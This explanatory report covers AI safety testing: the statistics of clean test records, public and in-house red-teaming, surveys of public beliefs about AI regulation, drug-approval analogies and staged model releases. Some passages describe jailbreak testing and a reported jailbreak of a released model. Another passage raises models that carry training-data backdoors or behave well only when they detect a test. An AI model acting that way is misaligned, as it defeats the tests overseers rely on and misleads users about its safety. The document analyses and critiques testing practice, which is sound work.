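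These rankings provide little evidence about testing because the developer and the deployer shared one option. A participant who blamed the company that tested the model gave the same answer as one who blamed the restaurant. Participants also couldn't declare a tie, so the rankings show the order of responsibility but not how much each party was assigned. Experiments on fault can separate the developer's responsibility from the deployer's by varying what each one did.

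### Ordinary users as testers

People can also form a view of testing by trying it themselves. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the US used a tool to probe a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair answers. They could talk to it about anything and flag whatever looked wrong. They held 551 conversations, mostly on topics related to their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they had expected.

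On average, participants found the chatbot more trustworthy afterward than before, whether or not they had detected a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because participants tended to treat the chatbot's answers as deliberate and reasoned, when a model generates them by drawing at random from likely words. Participants also judged trustworthiness by how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was.

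The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the same research, reports that many users checked for obvious problems, such as political favoritism or instructions for illegal acts. A professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations reassured them. A user might confirm that the chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb and still miss a stereotype in an ordinary answer. Developers train and test models heavily on refusing dangerous requests, so users who tried such requests were probably repeating a test that the company had already run many times.

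Trusting a chatbot more after finding a fault in it can be reasonable, for example if someone expected ten bad answers and got one. But everyone in the study probed the chatbot, so the rise in trust may have come mostly from spending time with something polite and helpful. Comparing them with a second group that used the same chatbot for ordinary tasks would show how much of the effect came from testing.

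For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (2025), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 123 US participants in December 2024 how likely a chatbot was to produce various bad outputs, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Offensive language averaged 1.69 and discriminatory content 2.16. False or unhelpful answers had the highest average, 2.86, just under the midpoint of 3. On average, participants neither trusted nor distrusted chatbots, but they largely agreed that chatbots were polite (3.88 out of 5).

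Tolsdorf and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort these people by their pattern of answers into three groups, which they called Hesitant Skeptics (37 people), Cautious Trusters (42) and Confident Adopters (44). The Skeptics saw more risk and less fairness than the others, and fewer of them used chatbots often. The Adopters saw the least risk, and two-thirds of them used chatbots more than once a week. The survey can't establish whether frequent use makes people confident or confident people use chatbots more, and with only 123 respondents the groups are tentative. It also had no questions about testing. Still, most of these people considered offensive output unlikely before anyone asked them to look for it, and a few polite conversations with a chatbot would only confirm that belief.

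### What a clean record can show

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failure. How high could the true failure rate still be? If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest surviving rate then solves this equation:

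(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record | Failures in a billion similar conversations |
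|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 780 million |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The first row uses the exact equation because the shortcut works only for small rates. It roughly describes a participant who had two conversations with the chatbot and found nothing wrong. Her experience is compatible with a chatbot that fails in three out of four such conversations. She has good reason to reject the idea that it fails every time, but she can conclude little else.

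The third row is closer to a company's position. A developer that sees no failures in 3,000 trials has run a respectable test, and a spokesperson could truthfully call the result perfect. But the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about a million failures in a billion similar conversations. It could also be far lower, or even zero. The rule gives only an upper limit, and lowering it takes more trials.

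A reader who sees a failure rate of 0% needs to know how many trials produced it. OpenAI reported 0% for Astra when it tested whether the model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. If a developer saw no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions often fail. Three thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than three thousand different questions. Testers usually ask more hostile questions than customers do, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower than the rate in tests. But attackers search for prompts that cause failures. Once they find one, they can reuse and share it, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common.

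More trials don't remove this difficulty, because nobody can try everything. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare the problem to testing ordinary software. A program with only 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a billion routes through it, so testers run a sample and infer how reliable the rest is, which requires an assumption about where the errors lie. A user can type almost anything into a language model, so testers have to infer much more from their sample. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that testing supports a prediction about a model's behavior but can't guarantee that behavior.

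They also point to models for which even the prediction would fail. Someone could tamper with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, or a model could behave well in tests and differently in use. Passing more tests doesn't help if the model can tell when it is being tested. But they argue only against guarantees, and much useful engineering proceeds without guarantees. They acknowledge some evidence that filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs make jailbreaks harder. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the variants with full safeguards refused throughout, which fits that evidence.

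"To a moderate extent" is therefore a reasonable answer to most of the questions in the June 2026 experiment. "To a very large extent" is hard to defend for preventing unexpected outcomes, because testers can check only some of the ways a model might behave unexpectedly. "Not at all" is wrong whenever a developer fixes the problems testers find.

### Public red-teaming

The choice of testers matters, as does the choice of prompts. In public red-teaming, organizers invite ordinary people to attack an AI system under set conditions. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new ways of evaluating AI, argues that these testers don't need expertise in attacking models, and that they are valuable because they reveal failures and unplanned uses that experts may not anticipate, for instance in other languages and cultures.

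*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three large testing exercises from late 2024. The first, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers chose testers for the second exercise, held in person, from the 30 highest scorers in the first. In the third, run with Singapore's government, testers looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

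The food, travel and film tasks are much closer to how most people use chatbots than a test about biological weapons is. The group that counts as "the public" also narrowed during the program, from anyone who wanted to join the first exercise to people with proven talent in the second. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can produce meaningful results and spread to other countries, though they give more detail on how to organize one than on what the testers found.

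A contest at Penn State gives better evidence of what untrained people can do. Fifty-two participants submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from eight AI models, and explained the bias. The researchers found that everyday users' intuitive approaches worked as well as experts' technical methods.

The contestants had a different task from the lay users who often failed to find the problems they expected, so the two results may not conflict. The contestants were looking for one kind of fault, bias, and they sent in examples of it. A contest collects only the successes people choose to submit, whereas Tolsdorf and colleagues also counted the conversations that found no problem. It seems that many untrained people can find faults in a chatbot when they have a clear goal, but that a typical user with a vague goal and a couple of conversations usually won't.

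Testers also differ in what they recognize as harm. According to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), earlier research found that people in a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A company whose testers all share one background could therefore run thousands of trials and still miss conversations that other people would have flagged. Faith leaders who took part in red-teaming with Lutz and Weyl (2026) drew attention to harms to whole communities, whereas testers usually think of harm to one user.

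Public testing can be hard on the people who do it. Some participants in earlier studies felt that the exercise was evaluating them rather than the AI, and members of a targeted group may have to read a lot of abuse aimed at their group. Researchers have so far done little to study the psychological effects.

### The "security theater" debate

In 2024, governments and companies were presenting red-teaming as a main answer to the risks of AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether it was security theater, meaning precautions that reassure people without doing much to protect them. They examined six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also reviewed 104 research papers.

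They based this on how little the exercises had in common. Organizers used the same word for different activities, often with a vague purpose. Experts sometimes had months to test a model without its safeguards, while crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Under time pressure, some testers kept using whatever kind of attack worked easily and left harder, possibly more serious risks unexamined. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

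Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as a solution to every possible risk came close to theater, but they allowed that companies might be using it effectively in private. They also found that in every exercise red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a strong reason to keep doing it.

A developer that finds a fault and repairs it has used the test well, and has no reason to abandon the model over that fault. The fact that no exercise stopped a release is therefore weaker evidence that testing failed than it first appears. But developers often gave no details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had fixed its model or only described the problem. A company's own testers also had a conflict of interest and might never recommend blocking a release, and outside testers who did recommend it had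 no power to enforce it.

Organizers of public exercises accept part of this criticism. Kennedy and colleagues designed theirs partly in response to complaints that in-house teams are too uniform and look for the harms developers have already listed. More varied testers address that complaint but don't remove the conflict of interest, because the company still decides what to do with the findings.

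Spelda and Stritecky go further and argue that people trust safety claims about AI, even though the available tools can't guarantee safety, because companies make their routines visible and announce research. On this view, a developer can test honestly and competently and still mislead the public, if people take the existence of a testing program as proof that the model is safe. The probing study makes this more plausible, since users' trust rose after a testing session even when the session had turned up faults.

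Testing practice has changed since 2024 in ways that answer some of the complaints. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to change the model before release, and SecureBio published a report, so it would be hard to call that work theater. But the conflict of interest remains, because OpenAI still made the release decision itself.

Outsiders also need to know what the testers were told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely. Some simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined it at length. In simulations with AI attackers, they then changed only the instructions, keeping the attacker and method the same, and found that the wording significantly affected how many attacks succeeded.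 A company could therefore report fewer successful attacks without making its model any safer, and readers couldn't tell unless it published the instructions along with the score.

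## Who people think checks a model before release

Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot reads its system card, let alone the instructions its testers followed. Many users may assume that a company couldn't release a dangerous chatbot, just as people buy toasters without inspecting the wiring because they assume a shop couldn't sell a dangerous one. Others may think that AI companies release whatever they like, but use the chatbots anyway.

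Whether people are right to believe in official checks depends on the country. In the US, those who think companies can release what they like are closer to the truth. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before launch but doesn't require it, and the agencies can't block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many public chatbots to go through a security assessment and registration.

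### What pollsters have asked

No published survey appears to have asked people whether a government body has to approve a new chatbot before a company may offer it to the public. Surveys of what people believe the current rules to be are rare in general. A pollster could learn a lot by asking this question and offering the answers "yes", "no", "the company only has to inform the government" and "don't know".

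Pollsters have asked more often which rules people want, or whether current rules go far enough, than who people think checks a model before release. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. But someone who answers "too little" may think that an agency approves chatbots carelessly or that no agency looks at them at all, and someone content with current regulation may think a strict check exists or may not want one.

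The broadest evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. A University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with some funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells assurance services. Only 17% of respondents knew of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their own country.

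People who don't know of any AI law may still assume that one exists, just as most people who step into an elevator assume it is regulated but couldn't name the regulations. Others may take never having heard of an AI law as a sign that there isn't one. In some countries they would have been nearly right, because many governments had no law written specifically for AI. But awareness was lowest, at 5%, in the Czech Republic, where the European Union's AI Act applies.

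The researchers also asked people whether they agreed with four statements: that AI regulation is adequate, that current law helps make the use of AI safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent comfortable. For the four statements combined, 43% agreed, with 55% agreeing in emerging economies and 37% in advanced ones.

| Country | Economy | Knew of an AI rule | Thought rules adequate | Neutral | Thought them inadequate |
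|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Emerging | Between 27% and 49% | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| China | Emerging | 49% | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Singapore | Advanced | 24% | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Norway | Advanced | 32% | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| Czech Republic | Advanced | 5% | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | Advanced | Under 17% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| United States | Advanced | Under 17% | 29% | 17% | 54% |
| Japan | Advanced | Under 17% | 23% | 27% | 50% |
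| All 47 countries | Both | 17% | 43% | 19% | 38% |

In the survey, 43% of people think the rules are adequate but only 17% know of any, so at least 26% must be satisfied with rules they can't identify. The true share is higher if some of those who know of rules think them inadequate. The minimum is 31% in the Czech Republic and more than 12% in the US. This is the best sign in the survey that many people assume someone is handling oversight.

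This is far from proof, because the statements were about using AI in a particular application, not releasing a model. A respondent might have been thinking of a hospital's own procedures. People also sometimes agree with a reassuring statement because they have no reason to object.

People who don't know about the law can also distrust the authorities. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a poll of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies and so has an interest in more testing. The poll also found that 68% had little or no confidence in official efforts to control the risks of AI. At least 40% (72 + 68 − 100) therefore lacked that confidence and had never heard of the Act, which is the main European law on AI.

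### Why countries differ

Government checks on chatbots might explain why people in China are more satisfied with the rules, but they can't explain why satisfaction is even higher in India, which has no comparable approval step. Wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since about half of Norwegians and Singaporeans think the rules are adequate. According to Gillespie and colleagues' *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), the gap between emerging and advanced economies remains after accounting for age and education.

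Confidence in government fits the figures better. Most people in China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. In the US, Japan and Ireland, at least half lacked that confidence, and no more than 30% thought the rules adequate. Perhaps people who can't judge the rules rely on their opinion of the government that makes them.

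A tendency to agree with survey statements, which is stronger in some countries, may also contribute. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, 57% agreed that AI regulation is needed, and a majority also agreed that there was already too much of it. A person can consistently hold both views, but a tendency to agree would produce the same result.

Opinions on whether the rules are adequate don't seem to follow changes in the law closely. Gillespie and colleagues asked similar questions in 17 of the countries in both 2022 and 2024, and the average answer didn't change. In Germany, the share who thought the rules adequate fell from 41% to 31%, although the EU adopted its AI Act in the meantime. Concern about AI's risks rose in Germany over the same period, which may explain the fall. Germans may instead have found the new law too weak, but most had probably never heard of it.

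People who think the rules are adequate tend to trust AI more (the correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a statistical model that compared several influences on trust, belief in the safeguards together with confidence in institutions had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks.

This suggests that a mistaken belief in official checks could lead people to trust AI too much. But a single survey can't show which causes the other, and people who already like AI may conclude that the rules are adequate. Part of the link also comes from overlap between the questions, since saying that there are enough safeguards to make you comfortable with AI is close to saying that you trust it.

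### Rules borrowed from other fields

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Seven wrongly thought that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, protected these conversations. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business partners, and most chatbot companies are neither.

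One of the seven reasoned that a chatbot able to draw on so much research must also have "the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". This person had apparently confused a chatbot that has read the law with one that is bound by it. Another treated ChatGPT as the equivalent of a licensed professional. Both had applied a rule from a field they knew to something that looked similar.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which examined the use of chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health, 13 participants didn't know which privacy rules governed chatbots or had no confidence in those rules. At least one stated correctly that ChatGPT isn't bound by HIPAA. Many feared that companies would sell their data, and some pointed to past scandals on social media platforms, which suggest that nobody stops the companies.

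People may also believe that a rule exists but doubt that it does much. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) found this view in online discussions, where one user objected that a patient can't sue over a HIPAA violation and can only file a complaint. A good survey would therefore ask separately whether people think a check exists and whether they think it works.

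All three studies are about privacy or healthcare, not safety testing. Their participants also chose to discuss these subjects, so the seven out of 21 can't be generalized to a third of the population. Still, the same reasoning could easily extend to testing, since someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of doctor may expect it to be licensed in some way.

A mark on a package could have a similar effect. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 British parents. BSI is the UK's national standards body and also sells product testing. It explains that the CE or UKCA mark on an AI toy covers hazards such as choking on small parts. No widely recognized scheme yet covers how the toy's AI behaves. A parent who sees a genuine safety mark on a talking bear could reasonably, but wrongly, assume it covers what the bear says.

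BSI didn't ask parents what they thought the existing marks meant, which would have tested this directly. It did find that 54% would be likely to let a child play unsupervised with an AI toy, compared with 51% for playing outside on the street, but 78% worried about how such devices might answer sensitive questions. So parents can let a child use a product without believing that anyone has made it safe, and buying it is poor evidence that they trust whoever checked it.

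News about government testing could also mislead people. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it had not been made public. Someone who half remembers a headline about the White House testing AI models might conclude that the government now approves them, and couldn't check that against the framework.

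### Expecting companies to rush

People sound much less confident that anyone is in charge when they are asked about companies and the most advanced AI. The most relevant survey, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), polled 2,000 US adults that autumn. Around half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". Only 5% supported this, so roughly 45% or more expected something they didn't support.

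That makes it unlikely that most Americans think a strict official examiner checks AI models before release. People often predict what they hope for, but here they predicted the opposite. However, the question was about AI that matches or exceeds human experts, not the chatbots already on sale. It also combined speed with safeguards and didn't mention the law. Someone might expect minimal safeguards because they think no rules exist, or that companies will get around the rules.

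The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has a stake in the answers, and its presentation of them accuses AI companies of hampering efforts to create meaningful guardrails. Respondents read short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before answering, which may have made them think of disaster films. A neutral pollster asking about a chatbot due next month might get calmer answers. About three-quarters of respondents wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", which suggests they did not think it already was.

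The British public is similarly wary. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a survey of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that favors binding rules on AI. In the survey, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 51% didn't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. These answers support the idea that people expect companies to get their way, but they don't show what people think a company must do before releasing a model, since a government can favor an industry and still inspect its products.

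Gillespie and colleagues described eight arrangements and asked whether each would make people more willing to trust an AI system.

| Arrangement | Would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organizations train staff in safe use | 84% |
| Humans can correct or override the system | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
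| The system follows international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable for failures | 82% |
| An independent third party gives assurance | 74% |

The 84% suggests that many people don't assume laws already govern AI, since the promise of such laws should add little to their trust if they did. The evidence is weak, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and can easily say yes to every arrangement. Average agreement across the eight arrangements ranged from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria.

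The differences between the arrangements are more informative than the high totals. An outside check ranked last, even though it would do the most to reduce reliance on developers' assessments of their own models. People may not know who would do the checking, or may suspect that the company pays them. They may also prefer protections they can use themselves, such as opting out.

On balance, the evidence so far suggests that people in wealthy countries expect companies to face fairly few restrictions, at least with the most advanced AI. But the same person might well assume that the chatbot on her doctor's website has passed some official test. The healthcare interviews suggest that these assumptions depend heavily on what a chatbot resembles, which polls about "AI" in general would not capture.

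### What Americans think drug approval means

Researchers have measured what people think official approval guarantees for prescription drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve these drugs before companies can sell them. In 2011, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth published a randomized trial with 2,944 American adults, which Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarizes. In the trial, 39% of participants believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

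The FDA approves a drug when its benefits outweigh the known risks, as CBS News explained. The benefits may be small, and some risks appear only after millions of people have taken the drug. Merck, for instance, withdrew its FDA-approved arthritis drug Vioxx after heart risks came to light.

Schwartz and Woloshin then tested whether a short explanation would change people's choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol, and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Lower cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. One group got no explanation, another read that improving a surrogate doesn't always benefit patients, and a third read the same explanation plus advice to ask for a drug that reduces heart attacks.

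Participants also chose between two heartburn drugs. According to slides on the National Academies website, the drugs had the same benefits and harms and differed only in how long they had been on the market. The two-sentence explanation included the year of approval and a warning that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people have used a new drug.

| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
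|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Heartburn drug approved eight years earlier | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The explanations shifted choices by 12 and 19 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 980 people, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. Also telling people what to ask for had no further effect, so apparently they could work out what to do once they had the relevant fact. Without the explanation, two-thirds chose the newer heartburn drug, although the only difference was that doctors had less experience with it.

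Cherla later found effects of a similar size among Americans choosing drugs. Learning that approval rested on an unvalidated surrogate changed decisions by 14.6 points, and learning that the size of the benefit was uncertain changed them by 12. The choices in both studies were hypothetical, and a patient whose doctor recommends a drug might give a two-sentence warning less weight.

Professional training helps people understand FDA approval, but only partly. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% of the pharmacists surveyed knew that approval typically means the benefits outweigh the harms, but 83% were wrong about what results approval requires. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. If so, pharmacists in general probably know less.

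### What carries over to AI

The trial's point about surrogates applies closely to AI. A score on a set of jailbreak prompts is a surrogate for how the product will behave among millions of users. People who hear that a model "passed its safety tests" could make the same mistake as those who assumed that lower cholesterol meant fewer heart attacks. The explanation about new drugs applies too, since some of a model's faults appear only in wide use. No one knows whether a sentence or two about this would change anyone's choice of chatbot, but the drug results make it worth trying.

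People could also misunderstand who writes the documents released with an AI model, as many do with drug labels. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) note in *The Drug Facts Box* that many doctors and patients think the FDA writes the labels. Manufacturers write them, and the FDA reviews and approves them. The label for a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept didn't tell doctors that the FDA's own medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approving that dose. AI developers also write their own system cards, but in the US no agency has to approve them.

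The lack of an approval step is also the main limit on the comparison. The 39% and the 25% overestimated a standard that exists, while an American who thinks the government approves chatbots believes in one that doesn't. Telling her that approval doesn't mean perfection would reinforce her belief that chatbots are approved. She would first need to hear that they aren't, and Schwartz and Woloshin didn't test that kind of correction.

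Drug approval is also more specific than approval of a general AI model could be. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition, and FDA reviewers then spend up to a year on the evidence, which usually includes at least two large randomized trials in patients with that condition. The same chatbot may write a poem, explain a contract and discuss a rash, and a government that approved it for all of these uses would be vouching for much more than the FDA does.

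One part of the 2011 research is closer to the AI case because it concerned rules that don't exist. PharmaTimes' *Many US adults believe FDA approves “very effective, safe” drugs only* reports that 25% of participants thought companies may advertise only extremely effective drugs, and 17% thought they may not advertise drugs with serious side effects. Although drugs are heavily regulated, these people assumed the law included further protections that seemed sensible to them. The best place to start looking for the same mistake about AI is chatbots that give medical advice, where seven of 21 users wrongly assumed that a privacy law protected them.

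## What people make of staged release and later changes to a model

AI developers sometimes release a model in stages, much as drug companies try a new medicine on small groups before they sell it widely. Developers may want time to see how people misuse a weaker version, or want defenders to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. They may also not have enough computers to serve everyone at once.

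Customers can't easily tell these reasons apart. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until the company had more computing capacity. A subscriber who missed that explanation would see the model disappear from the menu, just as they would if the company had withdrawn it because it was dangerous.

There is little direct evidence of what people make of staged release. Some of it comes from *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which examines Reddit posts from around the launches of several chatbots. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated voice and video features along with its new model GPT-4o, but most users had to wait for those features. One user asked where the demonstrated features were. Another, who paid for ChatGPT, asked the chatbot every day whether it could use the camera and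 reported, "It keeps saying no." A third had lost GPT-4o from an iPhone app and wondered whether OpenAI was making room for the new features.

None of the three mentioned safety testing as a possible reason for the wait. A few posts can't show how common such views are. Asking a chatbot about its own product is unreliable, because it has that information only if its training data or the company's instructions include it.

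### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

The best-known early case of staged release is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. That February it published a version 8% of the full size.

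OpenAI began to call this a staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review, so people who thought in February that it was simply withholding the model had not misread the announcement. It then released larger versions one at a time, while selected research institutions studied the full model. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that bigger models tend to write better, so findings from the smaller ones could guide decisions about the bigger ones.

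*How to Share Dangerous AI* summarizes what OpenAI had learned by August. OpenAI's research partners found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available, and it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. OpenAI released the full model that November.

Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. Others were more cautious. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the research group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so.

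The outcome doesn't settle the dispute. Perhaps GPT-2 was never dangerous, or perhaps the smaller versions were too weak to be worth misusing. The five reproductions show that OpenAI could have delayed the spread of such models by months at most. Its motives remain uncertain too, since a company can seek attention for a danger it sincerely believes in. Specialists had this argument when most people had never used a language model of this kind, so it doesn't show what the public thought.

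### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a more specific danger. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use so they could start repairing flaws before such models became common.

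The company planned to try its safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and hoped to offer models of this class widely once the safeguards were strong enough. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought this was a reasonable trade-off. But Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a commentator who suspected the claims were "overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves.

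Restricting a model keeps out most of the people who could check how dangerous it is. Some outsiders had access, though, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In June 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and combined about 15 sets of cybersecurity tests, most of which measured how well a model can exploit a flaw. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

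The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, software that experts had already checked heavily. People who called the danger pure hype were wrong about exploiting flaws but had a better case about finding them. Some of them had also relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

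Nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, explaining that it had built new safeguards in the meantime. Classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Suspicious requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected organizations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Someone who followed only the headlines, and didn't know about the new safeguards, could have concluded that the warning in April was false or that the release in June was reckless.

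So the warning and the release could both be right if the safeguards held. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, though the AI Security Institute made some progress toward one. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a report by Amazon researchers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was simple and exposed no flaw in the safety systems. A security expert who had seen the Amazon report thought the government's response was out of proportion.

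Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic suspended the model and restored access on July 1. Anthropic had added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. News of the episode could easily have misled people into thinking that US law requires approval before a release.

No poll appears to have asked Americans what they thought of the Mythos restriction. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mentions it as background to a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Sixty-five percent preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review. Someone with that preference might applaud Anthropic's caution or object that a company had made the decision alone.

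Many people may not have heard of staged release. Caltech found in March 2026 that 74% of registered voters had heard of OpenAI, compared with 96% for Amazon and Google. In three surveys Epoch AI ran with the polling firm Ipsos that March and April, between 3% and 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week.

### "Preview" and "beta" labels

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "gated research preview". OpenAI had also called ChatGPT a research preview when it opened the chatbot to everyone in November 2022. People can therefore learn little from the term "research preview" about who can use a product or how far its testing has gone. "Beta", the usual label for unfinished software, is just as vague.

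Either label might make people more careful, since they would expect faults. It might also make them more forgiving, so that they ignore errors they would otherwise report. And if they think a company removes the label once it has fixed the faults, they may trust the finished version too much.

People's behavior may also differ from their expectations. A user could agree that a beta product makes mistakes and still not check its answers. An experiment could test this by planting an error in a chatbot's reply, showing the "beta" label to only some users, and comparing how many in each group catch the error.

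### Suspicions that a company has weakened a model

Labels at least tell users that a product may change. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to an AI system in use that materially affects users' experience without public disclosure. The company may adjust a safety classifier without changing the model's parameters, or switch to another model mid-conversation. Users would notice only that the answers were different.

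Complaints alone can't prove that a company has changed a model, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and a million people each ask it ten questions a day. Each day about 13,000 of them will get four or more bad answers, even if the model hasn't changed. Some of them will complain online, where they will find others who had the same experience.

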